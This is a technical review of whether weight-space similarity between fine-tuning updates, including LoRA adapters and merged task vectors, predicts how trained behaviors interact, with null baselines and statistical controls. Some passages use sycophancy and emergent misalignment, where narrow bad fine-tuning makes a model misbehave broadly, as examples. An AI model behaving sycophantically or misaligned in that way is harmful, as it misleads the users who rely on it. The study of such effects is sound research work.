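# Does weight-space similarity between fine-tuning updates predict how trained behaviors interact?

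## Fine-tuning updates and what it means for behaviors to interact

Fine-tuning is further training that developers give a neural network after its general training, using a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. It changes the network's weights, the numbers (billions in a large language model) that determine the network's output for a given input. Developers fine-tune models to write code, summarize documents or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can also leave a model with unintended habits, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. All of these are trained behaviors. Some are skills that a test can score on a single task, while others, including sycophancy, are dispositions that show up across many situations.

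When one model has two trained behaviors, both may survive intact, one may damage the other, or the two together may produce more of something than either did alone. Each round of fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and researchers can calculate how similar two of these changes are without running the model. It is an open question whether that similarity predicts how the behaviors will affect each other.

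### Updates and LoRA

Write θ_base for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_tuned for the weights after it. The update is the difference:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Researchers who merge models call the update τ a task vector. In a toy network with weights (4, 1, 3), fine-tuning on behavior A might move the weights to (5, 3, 5), so τ_A = (1, 2, 2). Fine-tuning the same base on behavior B might move them to (6, 0, 5), so τ_B = (2, −1, 2). Each update to GPT-3 would be a list of 175 billion numbers.

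Comparing two fine-tuning updates in weight space only makes sense if both models started from the same base. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the units inside a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the function the network computes. Two networks trained from separate starting points can therefore behave alike while their weights look unrelated. Fine-tuning from a common base mostly avoids this problem because each unit keeps its role from the original training.

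Many of the updates that researchers compare come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix it adapts. (These letters are the customary names of the matrices and have nothing to do with behaviors A and B.) The update to that weight matrix is their product, usually multiplied by a fixed constant:

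ΔW = BA

If the weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full update contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, for a total of 131,072 numbers. This limits ΔW to at most 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues found that such a limit does little harm. In GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model initially matches the base model. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, point out that zeros in A and random numbers in B give the same starting point. Zeros in both would not work, because each matrix's gradient is multiplied by the other matrix, so neither would change. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product (doubling B and halving A leaves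 it unchanged), so the update to compare is the product BA rather than A and B separately.

### Task arithmetic

Since updates are lists of numbers, anyone can add them. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, does just that:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

Here λ is a scaling coefficient, often below 1. In the toy network, the merged weights are (7, 2, 7) when λ = 1. To try to remove a behavior, researchers subtract an update instead of adding it, which they call negation.

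Adding and subtracting updates works fairly well, though it is not obvious that it should. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested it on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, using eight image-classification tasks. In the smallest model tested, adding all eight updates to the base raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. That was about 77% of the accuracy that the eight separately fine-tuned models achieved on their own tasks. In the largest model, the corresponding figure was about 89%. Subtracting one task's update from the smallest model cut accuracy on that task from 48.4% to 24.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, an image collection used as a control task, fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%.

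Task arithmetic is the simplest kind of model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models by operating on their weights. More complex methods trim or rotate the updates before adding them.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of likeness between two updates is cosine similarity. Flatten each update into one long vector, take the inner product, and divide by the product of the lengths:

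cos(τ_A, τ_B) = (τ_A · τ_B) / (‖τ_A‖ ‖τ_B‖)

For the toy updates, the inner product is (1 × 2) + (2 × −1) + (2 × 2) = 4. Both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is 4/9, or about 0.44. A cosine of 1 means two updates point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles). The toy updates move the first and third weights in the same direction and the second in opposite directions.

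Similarity should be measured between the updates, not the whole models. The cosine between the two fine-tuned toy models, (5, 3, 5) and (6, 0, 5), is about 0.92, mostly because they share a base.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the updates. Doubling τ_B leaves the similarity at 0.44 but may change the merged model a lot. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how often a merged CLIP model's predictions differed from each single-task model's predictions on inputs from that model's task. The disagreement was small near the base model and grew once they scaled both updates beyond their trained size.

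It is unclear, even intuitively, whether a high cosine similarity between two updates should make them easier or harder to merge. Updates that push on the same weights might interfere with each other. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite intuition in *Demystifying Mergeability*, that updates pointing in similar directions may interfere less.

### Measuring interaction

To say whether two behaviors interact, one first needs to know what would happen if they did not. The standard answer uses four models: the base, the base with update A, the base with update B, and the base with both. Score all four on the same behavior. Then

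interaction = score(both) − score(A) − score(B) + score(base)

In this invented example, the score is the rate of sycophantic answers. The base model gives them 10% of the time, the model with A 40%, and the model with B 15%. On its own, A adds 30 points and B adds 5. If the effects added up, the model with both would reach 10 + 30 + 5 = 45%. It reaches 70%, so the interaction is +25 points. The base score has a plus sign in the formula because subtracting both single-update scores removes it twice.

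*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) applies the same four-way difference to the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. Others apply it to whole distributions over the next word.

Interaction differs from interference, which is harm that one update does to the behavior another update trained. If B had lowered sycophancy from 10% to 0%, the additive prediction for the model with both updates would be 40 + 0 − 10 = 30%. If that model did show 30%, there would be no interaction. But A's behavior would have dropped from 40% to 30%, which someone who wanted that behavior would call interference. Merging studies mostly report this kind of harm, often as accuracy lost relative to the single-task models. The extreme case is merging collapse, where a behavior that each model had alone largely disappears after the merge.

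The size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, depends on the scale. Rates cannot pass 100%, so an additive prediction on rates can come out impossible. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no ceiling. The invented sycophancy figures look like this on the two scales:

| Scale | Base | With A | With B | Additive prediction | With both | Interaction |
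|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10% | 40% | 15% | 45% | 70% | +25 points |
| Log-odds | −2.20 | −0.41 | −1.73 | 0.06 (a rate of 51%) | 0.85 | +0.79 |

At 70%, the interaction is positive on both scales, but the result is 25 points above the rate prediction and only 19 above the log-odds prediction once that is converted back to a rate. If the model with both updates had reached 48%, the interaction would have been +3 points on rates but negative on log-odds. Neither scale is the true one, and Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), who add effects on logits (the raw scores a language model assigns to each possible next word) in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, describe their method as "a chosen operationalization of additivity".

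The same definition shows why similarity need not predict interaction. If a network's output were the sum of its weights, every pair of updates would have an interaction of zero, even two identical ones. If the output were instead the first weight times the second, two updates with a cosine of zero could interact. For example, starting from weights (4, 1, 3), suppose one update adds 1 to the first weight and the other adds 1 to the second. The output is 4 for the base, 5 and 8 for the single updates, and 10 for both, so the interaction is 10 − 5 − 8 + 4 = 1.

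More generally, for small updates the interaction in a smooth output is approximately τ_Aᵀ H τ_B, where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the weights. This is proportional to the inner product, the numerator of cosine similarity, only if H is a multiple of the identity matrix, which it isn't in real networks. Cosine similarity could still be a useful guide if the inner product and the interaction are correlated for the updates that training produces, but only experiments can show whether they are.

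### Three ways to give one model two behaviors

Merging is one way to produce a model with both behaviors. It adds together two updates, each trained separately from the same base model. Neither update can adjust to the other during training, so any problems from combining them arise when they are added.

A developer can also train the behaviors one after the other. The second run then starts from θ_base + τ_A, where the same examples move the weights in somewhat different directions than they would from θ_base. The second update therefore differs from τ_B, and the order of training can matter.

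Or the developer can mix the two sets of examples and train once. Training can then find weights that produce both behaviors, but it yields a single update rather than separate updates for A and B. Measuring the cosine between them requires training each behavior separately as well.

Merging updates and training on mixed data can give different results. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the two on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as reckless medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. One model was trained on a mixture of bad data from four domains, and the other was built by adding four single-domain LoRA updates. The first score measured how far fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. On this score the mixed-data model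 looked more misaligned, at 128.2 against 115.6 for the merged model. A second score also took account of the log-probability of well-behaved answers, which had risen too. On that score the merged model looked more misaligned, by 9.2.

Nearly all the evidence on weight similarity concerns merging. Merging takes by far the least compute to study, because once the individual updates exist, they can be combined by addition without more training. Applying these results to sequential or mixed training is an extrapolation, and Nadaf's comparison is a reason to be careful with it.

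### What a prediction from weights would be worth

The work of testing pairs grows quickly with the number of behaviors. With n behaviors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten behaviors and 4,950 for a hundred, not counting combinations of three. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on 20 tasks, which gave 190 pairs, and examined five merging methods, so they had 950 merged models to build and score. Some pairs merge with almost no loss and others fail badly, and it is hard to predict which.

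A number computed from the updates alone would let developers screen the pairs and test only the doubtful ones. Zhou and colleagues assembled 28 candidate measures for this purpose. Eighteen need only the updates, and the other ten also need a small sample of data to run through the models.

Such screening works only if the similarity between two updates predicts how the trained behaviors will combine. Two updates can be more similar than unrelated ones would be, and that similarity can even show that the models were trained on related data, without predicting how the behaviors will interact.

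Researchers hold roughly four views. The first is that similar updates interfere with each other and dissimilar ones mostly do not, which goes back to a remark by Ilharco and colleagues that updates for different tasks tend to be nearly orthogonal. The second is that weight-space similarity does not reliably predict interference. The third is that a single cosine over all the weights is too crude, and that researchers should instead compare subspaces, the few main directions in which each weight matrix has changed. The fourth is that no comparison of two updates is enough, because the same update can affect different models differently, so researchers have to measure its effect on the model that receives it.

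## What similarity, and what correlation, to expect by chance

The two updates in the toy network had a cosine of 0.44, which is unremarkable because two random directions in three dimensions have a cosine at least that far from zero 56% of the time. In a model with 7 billion weights, even a cosine of 0.00044 would be far outside the range expected from random directions. To interpret a similarity figure, researchers need a null baseline, which is the similarity to expect when the updates have nothing relevant in common. If they then correlate similarity with interaction across many pairs, they need a separate null baseline for that correlation.

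### Random directions

Suppose u and v are independent random vectors of length 1 in D dimensions, and that their distribution is isotropic, meaning that it favors no direction. Their cosine is the sum of the products u_i v_i. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives its mean and variance from symmetry alone. The squared coordinates of u add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/D. Flipping the sign of one coordinate leaves the distribution unchanged, so each coordinate averages zero, and so does the product of any two different coordinates. Therefore

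E[u · v] = 0

Var(u · v) = D × (1/D) × (1/D) = 1/D

The standard deviation is 1/√D. For 7 billion weights, that is about 0.000012.

Cosines between real updates easily exceed this null. *Mind the Domain Gap* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on the same mathematics problems with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model's own successful attempts. The two updates had a cosine of 0.0031. The researchers calculated that shuffling the values of the GRPO update within each weight matrix would give cosines with a standard deviation of 0.0000167, almost exactly 1/√D for the 3.6 billion weights in those matrices. The real cosine is 184 standard deviations above that null, but its square is about 0.00001, so each update accounts for only a thousandth of one percent of the other's squared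 length.

The number of standard deviations between a cosine and zero is roughly the cosine multiplied by √D, where D is the number of weights, so the same cosine is more standard deviations from zero in a larger model. A cosine of 0.001 is 10 standard deviations from zero in a model with 100 million weights and 84 in a model with 7 billion.

### Directions that training favors

Training changes some combinations of weights far more than others, so updates are not isotropic. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the updates that different fine-tuning runs might produce, and suppose for now that these updates average to zero. The squared inner product of two independent updates then averages tr(Σ²), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the squared length of each averages tr(Σ). The variance of the cosine is therefore roughly tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)², and an effective dimension takes the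 place of D:

D_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) describes this quantity, the participation ratio, as a continuous analogue of a matrix's rank. The participation ratio equals D when the variance is the same in every direction and can be much smaller otherwise. If half of the variance lies evenly in 100 directions and the other half is spread over billions, D_eff is about 400 and the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.05, about 4,000 times the isotropic figure for 7 billion weights. Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* that the variance of the cosine is smallest when all the eigenvalues of Σ are equal, so the isotropic null is the narrowest one.

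Shuffling an update's values does not solve the problem, because it also destroys the covariance. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) compares two nulls for word embeddings. One draws random points with the same covariance as the data. The other keeps each coordinate's distribution but removes the covariance. A result that exceeds only the second null may be due to the covariance alone. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues could have found 184 standard deviations simply because both runs changed the weights in ways that fine-tuning this model usually does.

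Updates may also share a nonzero average μ, for example because all fine-tuning on questions and answers pushes the weights partly the same way. This raises every cosine. If the rest of each update is independent, the expected cosine is roughly

E[cos] ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr Σ)

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) likewise points out that the average cosine between vectors inside language models approaches 1 when their mean is far from the origin, whatever the shape of their distribution.

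In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate LoRA adapter (a set of B and A matrices) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of 150 Wikipedia articles and questions about it. Among the 11,175 pairs of adapters, the cosine averaged 0.0066 and always lay between 0.004 and 0.013. If the updates had no common direction, about half of these cosines would be negative. By the formula above, the common part makes up about 0.7% of the squared length of a typical matrix's update.

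The common part may well reflect real learning, since all the adapters learned to extract answers from a text in the prompt. In the larger collections Pulici and colleagues tested, when an article was in the prompt, an adapter trained on a different article improved on the base model by 82% as much as the article's own adapter did. But all 150 adapters share this direction, so it can't be used to identify which of them are especially alike.

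One remedy is to subtract the average update before computing cosines, but this changes the cosine to expect by chance. If n updates are orthogonal and equally long, subtracting their average gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1). With six behaviors that is −0.2, so a researcher who still expected zero would wrongly conclude that the behaviors oppose each other.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with differences between text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent passages. They treated the isotropic null as an idealized reference and also tested what happened when they flipped the sign of each difference vector at random. This keeps the axes that the vectors favor but removes any tendency to point the same way along them. Researchers could randomly flip the sign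 of each whole update to test for a common direction.

### Why LoRA adapters can look unrelated

With LoRA, one can also make the opposite mistake and take a low cosine as evidence that two adapters were trained differently. Two adapters can receive identical training signals and still have a cosine close to zero, because each starts from its own random matrix A.

Pulici and colleagues derive how small the cosine would be. Let G be the gradient with respect to the full weight matrix, d_in the number of columns in that matrix, and r the rank of the adapter. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient for B is GAᵀ. If A stays near its starting values, B grows in proportion to GAᵀ, so the update BA grows in proportion to GAᵀA. AᵀA is approximately, up to scale, a projection P that keeps r random directions out of d_in.

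Two adapters that receive the same G therefore have updates proportional to GP₁ and GP₂. Each projection keeps a fraction r/d_in of the squared length of G. Only the part that survives both projections contributes to the inner product, and on average that is a fraction (r/d_in)². The cosine is therefore about

(r/d_in)² ‖G‖² / ((r/d_in) ‖G‖²) = r/d_in

At rank 16, with 4,096 columns, the expected cosine is 16/4,096, or about 0.004. A cosine that small does not show that two adapters learned different things, because they could have had the same gradients throughout training.

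The adapters in the Wikipedia study had rank 8, for which the reference value averages 0.0018 across the model's matrices. The observed mean of 0.0066 is nearly four times that. Pulici and colleagues conclude that the A matrices moved from their initial values toward input directions that the adapters share. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while most LoRA training uses more elaborate optimizers, so r/d_in is a rough guide rather than a limit.

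Starting every adapter from the same A would avoid the problem, because the two projections would be identical and identical gradients would give a cosine of 1. It would also widen the null distribution, because both updates would begin in the same r × d_out dimensions, where d_out is the number of rows. For a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, the standard deviation of a chance cosine rises from 0.0002 to 0.004. A study that compares LoRA updates should state whether they started from the same A. If only some pairs did, the cosines will partly reflect that difference.

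### Floors and ceilings

A cosine is easier to interpret next to measured values for unrelated updates and for updates that should be similar. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) reports both. McClendon trained two specialists from Qwen3-8B, using rank-16 LoRA and reinforcement learning, on tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model carries out everyday digital tasks in simulated apps. One specialist trained on the easiest of the three difficulty levels and the other on the middle one. The cosine between their updates rose from 0.002 after the first iteration of training to between 0.06 and 0.10.

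McClendon estimated chance similarity by pairing random rank-16 adapters of the same shapes, and found cosines below 0.0001. He set an upper reference point by comparing two checkpoints from a single run, which had a cosine of about 0.80. He chose not to report distances from the chance level in standard deviations, because that level varies so little that such scores are "inflated and uninformative".

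The value of 0.06 is too far above the floor to be an accident of high-dimensional geometry. It is also about 15 times the r/d_in reference value for matrices with 4,096 columns, which is a stricter comparison. But the 0.002 after the first iteration is about half that reference value, so it is not evidence that the two sets of tasks began by pushing the weights in unrelated directions.

The ceiling is more questionable. A later checkpoint retains most of what the run had learned by an earlier one, so the cosine between their updates is almost guaranteed to be high. A fairer ceiling would be a second, independent run on the same kind of data.

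Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, made such runs. He fine-tuned all the weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instructions with answers, on Wikipedia text and on code. He repeated each run with a new random seed and a new sample of the same kind of data. He also trained on Wikipedia text with the words shuffled. The cosines below are averages over weight matrices, and the last column is for Qwen.

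| Pair of updates | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M | Training examples in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two runs | 0.189 | 0.420 | 19% |
| Wikipedia, two runs | 0.080 | 0.329 | 1% |
| Code, two runs | 0.083 | 0.337 | 6% |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.006 | 0.004 | – |
| Instructions and code | 0.003 | 0.004 | – |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.004 | 0.003 | – |
| Instructions and shuffled words | 0.002 | 0.001 | – |
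| Wikipedia and shuffled words | 0.068 | 0.100 | 100% |

The cosine between repeated runs is at least 13 times the cosine between runs on different kinds of data, so in this setting it clearly depends on what a model trained on. The two Wikipedia runs show that updates can be similar without the runs sharing many examples.

Even the unrelated pairs have cosines far above the random-vector null. If the updates were random matrices with the shapes found in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cosine averaged over those matrices would have a standard deviation of about 0.00013. The cosine between the instructions and code updates is more than 20 standard deviations above zero. Rejecting this null shows only that both updates came from fine-tuning the same model.

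The ceiling also depends heavily on the model. For Wikipedia text, it is 0.08 in one model and 0.33 in the other, so no fixed threshold for "similar" could suit both.

The cosine of 0.06 to 0.10 between McClendon's specialists, which he describes as near-orthogonal, is about what Altaf found for two Qwen runs on the same kind of data. The comparison is loose, because one study used LoRA with reinforcement learning and the other used full fine-tuning. A second seed for each specialist would give a proper ceiling, but McClendon trained only one of each. Jiang and colleagues' cosine of 0.0031 falls among Altaf's values for unrelated data, although both of their updates taught the same skill from the same problems. Their SFT update was also about 19 times as long as their GRPO update. A low cosine can therefore come from a difference in training method as well as from a difference in content.

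### Controls

A study of similarity between behaviors should include runs with a second seed for at least some of the behaviors. Altaf's second runs changed both the seed and the data sample, so we can't tell from them how much each lowers the cosine. Changing one at a time would separate the two effects. For LoRA, if the runs in the main comparisons start from different A matrices, the second-seed runs should also start from a different A.

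The study should also include a benign fine-tune, trained the same way on data unrelated to the behaviors. Suppose an update for sycophancy and an update for deception have a cosine similarity of 0.02. If each also has a cosine similarity of 0.02 with an update trained on cooking recipes, the similarity isn't specific to sycophancy and deception. Altaf argues for this kind of control in studies of alignment, because an apparent effect of alignment training may be common to all fine-tuning.

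A closer control keeps the training data but removes what the model is meant to learn from it. Altaf tried this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. In the control run, he swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. Two real DPO runs had a cosine of 0.084. The second had a cosine of only 0.001 with the control, although it had 16% of pairs in common with each of the other two runs. This suggests that the cosine reflects the preference and not just the text. But the first real run, which used exactly the same pairs as the control, had a cosine of 0.040 with it. Altaf also had only one control run, on one model, and he does not treat the difference between 0.084 and 0.001 as a measurement of the preference alone.

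Random matrices are also a useful baseline, preferably with the same singular values as the real update. Singular values measure how strongly an update acts along each of its main directions. McClendon found that matching them makes almost no difference to the cosine, because two updates can be equally concentrated in entirely different directions. Matching matters more for subspace overlap, which depends on picking out the strongest directions.

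Random updates are also a useful control for interference. Altaf took the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B and added a random update as large as the instruction-tuning update. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 64.5% to 11.9%, partly because the model rambled until it reached the length limit. In so many dimensions, a random update has a cosine of almost zero with the real one, so a nearly orthogonal update can still do harm. Trained updates usually do much less damage than random ones, but researchers should still measure the effect of an unrelated update of the same length before attributing interference to similarity.

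Researchers should also check that they have the right base model. Altaf found that the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B did not descend from the main released version of its base, yet the difference between them still looked like a plausible update. If someone subtracted the wrong base from two fine-tuned models, both results would contain the same large error, and unrelated updates could appear almost identical. Researchers can detect this mistake by computing the cosine between each model's complete weights and those of its supposed base. This cosine was at least 0.99 for the ordinary instruction-tuned models that Altaf checked and 0.00 for the mismatched OLMo pair.

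### Testing a correlation across pairs

To find out whether similarity predicts interaction, researchers have to measure both for many pairs of updates and check whether the two correlate. The pairs are not independent, because they share updates. Six behaviors, with one update each, make 15 pairs, and each update appears in five of them. The 190 pairs that Zhou and colleagues merged came from just 20 tasks.

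A single unusual behavior can produce a strong correlation across pairs. Suppose there are six behaviors, A to F. The five pairs that include F each have a cosine of 0.02 and lose 20 points of accuracy after merging, while the other ten each have a cosine of 0.005 and lose 5 points. Across the 15 pairs, the correlation between cosine and accuracy loss is 1, only because F happens to have both higher cosines and larger losses. A standard test would find this correlation significant, because it treats the pairs as independent and so puts the threshold at the 5% level at 0.51.

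The Mantel test takes account of this. It puts the cosines in one six-by-six table, indexed by behavior, and the losses in another, then computes the correlation between the two tables over the 15 pairs. It then reorders the behavior labels on one table, moving whole rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation for each of the 720 possible orders. The p-value is the share of orders that give a correlation at least as high as the original.

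In the example, F keeps its place in 120 of the 720 orders, and each of those gives a correlation of 1. The p-value is 120/720, or about 0.17, which is weak evidence. Shuffling the 15 pairs separately would hide this weakness because it would break up the five pairs that contain F.

The correction can be large. Pulici and colleagues found a correlation of 0.122 between the subspace overlap of two adapters and the similarity of the articles they were trained on. If the 11,175 pairs were independent, that would be about 13 standard deviations above zero. They instead shuffled the article labels across the 150 adapters (the Mantel procedure, though they do not use the name) and found that the correlation was 4.4 standard deviations above the null mean. This was still clearly not chance (p < 0.001), but the pairs carried only about as much information as 1,300 independent ones.

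The Mantel test has little power when there are few behaviors. Four behaviors can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.04. The test also doesn't control for a third factor, such as the length of the updates. In McClendon's runs, the cosine between the specialists rose as their updates grew about four times longer. If longer updates also do more damage after merging, cosine and damage will be correlated even if the direction of the updates has no effect.

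A small p-value also doesn't show how well similarity would predict the interactions of a new behavior. Leave-one-behavior-out validation tests this by fitting the relationship between cosine and interaction on the ten pairs among five of the six behaviors, then predicting the five pairs that contain the sixth. This is repeated with each behavior left out in turn. In the invented example, the predictions fail when F is left out, because the remaining ten pairs are all alike and provide no basis for predicting a 20-point loss.

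Leaving out one pair at a time is a much easier test to pass. If the missing pair is A and B, eight of the 14 remaining pairs still contain one of them, and a flexible enough model can learn that A is fragile from those pairs without using similarity. The predictions should also beat simple alternatives, such as always guessing the average interaction or using only the lengths of the updates.

Pulici and colleagues took a similar precaution when they looked for the layers whose weight distances best matched the distances between articles. They chose the layers on half of the adapters and scored them on the other half. Compared with using the same adapters for both steps, this lowered the rank correlation from 0.318 to 0.296. The share of an adapter's nearest neighbors that came from the same field fell more, from 0.746 to 0.616.

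### Detectable is not the same as predictive

The correlation of 0.122 in the Wikipedia study is well above chance, but it accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance. Using it to predict how similar two articles are would reduce the typical error by less than 1%. Conversely, with six behaviors, a correlation strong enough to be useful for screening could easily fail to reach significance.

The weights can also hold plenty of information that is not the information needed. Across all layers combined, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbors in weight space came from the same field as its own article, such as law or biology, compared with 16% by chance. Pulici and colleagues then tested whether this closeness was useful in practice. For each of 30 further articles, they searched a bank of 120 other adapters for the one closest in weight space to the article's own. In 26 of the 30 cases,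 that adapter came from the same field as the article.

However, the chosen adapters helped little with the content. When the model had to fill in missing facts without seeing the article, its recall was 0.435 with the chosen adapter, 0.415 with a random one and 0.507 with the article's own. The 95% interval for the chosen adapter's advantage over a random one was −0.038 to 0.075, so the experiment found no clear benefit but was too small to exclude one almost as large as that of the article's own adapter.

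Low cosines did not guarantee good merges either. When Pulici and colleagues merged 16 or more of their adapters, the merged models kept only 12% to 16% of the adapters' advantage in recalling facts, while a single adapter trained on all the articles together kept 94%. The updates were nearly orthogonal, so they should have combined well if only similar updates interfere. But the loss may come from dilution rather than interference, since averaging 16 adapters cuts each one to a sixteenth of its strength. McClendon's two specialists had a cosine about ten times higher, and merging them worked about as well as training one model on both sets of tasks. The merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5% of 168 test tasks, depending on the merging method, and the jointly trained model completed 16.1%, a difference within the noise. The two studies merged different numbers of adapters and tested different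 abilities, so they do not show that a higher cosine makes merging easier.

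## The case that similar updates interfere

The idea that similar updates interfere began as a guess about why adding updates works. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on eight image-classification tasks and found that most cosines between the updates were close to zero. They speculated that this was why they could add the updates with so little interference. The highest cosines were between related tasks. MNIST and SVHN both involve recognizing digits, which also helps with the traffic signs in GTSRB, and EuroSAT and RESISC45 both contain satellite images.

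The merged models fit this explanation. Across the 28 pairs of tasks, models with two updates kept an average of 98.9% of the single-task models' accuracy, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. CLIP also seems to tolerate movement in irrelevant directions. When Ilharco and colleagues moved the smallest model along a random vector, with each layer as long as in a real update, its average accuracy fell only from 48.3% to 45.7%. (Altaf's random update did far more damage to a language model's math score, so not every model is this tolerant.)

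These results provide little evidence about whether more similar pairs merge worse, because an average loss of 1.1% leaves little room for differences between pairs. Even if the four most similar pairs accounted for all of the loss, each would have lost only about 8%. In one case similarity helped, since adding the MNIST update alone can improve accuracy on SVHN.

### Overshooting in a shared direction

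The best argument for the view is a simple calculation. Suppose each of T updates is the sum of a shared component s and a part of its own, u_i. Adding them with coefficient λ gives

λ(τ_1 + … + τ_T) = Tλ s + λ(u_1 + … + u_T)

When T updates are merged with coefficient λ, each update's own part is scaled by λ, but the component s that they all share is scaled by Tλ. With eight updates and λ = 0.3, the merged model moves 2.4 times as far along s as any single-task model did.

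This overshoot could do a lot of harm. Suppose the loss along s is a parabola with its minimum at s, where fine-tuning stopped. The base model is one unit from the minimum and the merged model is 1.4 units past it, so the merged model's excess loss in this direction is 1.4² = 1.96 times the base model's, which is worse than not training at all. Lowering λ to 1/8 would return the shared component to s, but it would also shrink the part unique to each update to an eighth of its trained size.

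Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues, in *Interfering with Interference*, state the view most strongly. The trouble with merged models, they argue, is that the updates "are too similar". For any one task, the other updates are a disturbance, and its squared length is

λ² (Σ ‖τ_j‖² + 2 Σ ‖τ_l‖ ‖τ_j‖ cos(τ_l, τ_j))

where the first sum runs over the other updates and the second over pairs of them. Positive cosines make the disturbance longer.

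They tested this by scrambling the eight CLIP updates before adding them. They shuffled similar layers within each update and flipped the signs of random columns, then reversed a task's scrambling to run that task. This reduced the cosines between the three updates for which they list them from 0.018–0.029 to at most 0.0002. Average accuracy rose from 69.8% to 89.9%, almost matching the 90.3% of the separate models.

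The lower cosines probably explain little of this impressive gain. If every pair had a cosine of 0.023, the average of the three, reducing it to zero would shorten the combined disturbance from the seven other updates by only about 6%. Scrambling also turns those updates into directions that no training run produced, which may affect the network much less, and it let the researchers use a larger λ. Besides, the method produces different weights for each task, so no single model has all eight behaviors.

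### Changing the similarity on purpose

Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, offer both a derivation and a more direct experiment. They define the merging gap for task i as the loss of the merged model minus the loss of a model with only that task's update, at the same strength:

G_i = L_i(θ_base + Σ_j λ_j τ_j) − L_i(θ_base + λ_i τ_i)

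They then assume that the updates are small enough for the loss to change linearly. The gap becomes the sum, over the other updates, of λ_j times the inner product of τ_j with the gradient of L_i at the base. Since computing that gradient takes data they may not have, they replace it with k_i τ_i, where k_i is negative, on the grounds that an update is roughly an accumulation of gradient steps. This gives

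G_i ≈ k_i Σ_{j≠i} λ_j (τ_i · τ_j)

If all the updates are orthogonal, every inner product is zero and the gap vanishes.

So orthogonal updates give a zero gap if both approximations hold. But the same formula implies that similar updates help each other rather than interfere. With k_i negative and λ_j positive, a positive cosine makes the gap negative, so the merged model should have a lower loss than the model with one update. That would explain why the MNIST update helps on SVHN. The derivation leaves out the curvature of the loss, which causes overshoot.

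The experiment is stronger evidence than the derivation. Xiong and colleagues subtract a single vector δ from all eight CLIP updates. They choose δ to bring the cosines as close to zero as possible, with a penalty on its length so that each update still works on its own task. They then reverse the objective to find a δ that raises the cosines. The table gives average accuracy on the eight tasks.

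| Updates | Single-task models, ViT-B/32 | Merged, ViT-B/32 | Single-task models, ViT-L/14 | Merged, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.8% | 69.1% | 94.2% | 84.5% |
| Cosines lowered | 90.9% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| Cosines raised | 90.6% | 31.8% | 94.4% | 55.5% |

Raising the cosines between updates barely affects the single-task models, but the merged models do worse than the base models, which score 48.0% and 64.5%. On Cars, a set of car photographs, the smaller model's accuracy falls from 76.6% with the altered Cars update alone to 1.1% after merging. The merged model still scores 92.6% on MNIST.

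The overshoot calculation predicts this. Subtracting δ from every update gives them all the shared component −δ. A single-task model contains −δ once, which does little harm. The researchers' usual search for λ starts at 0.3, which gives the merged model 2.4 times that amount.

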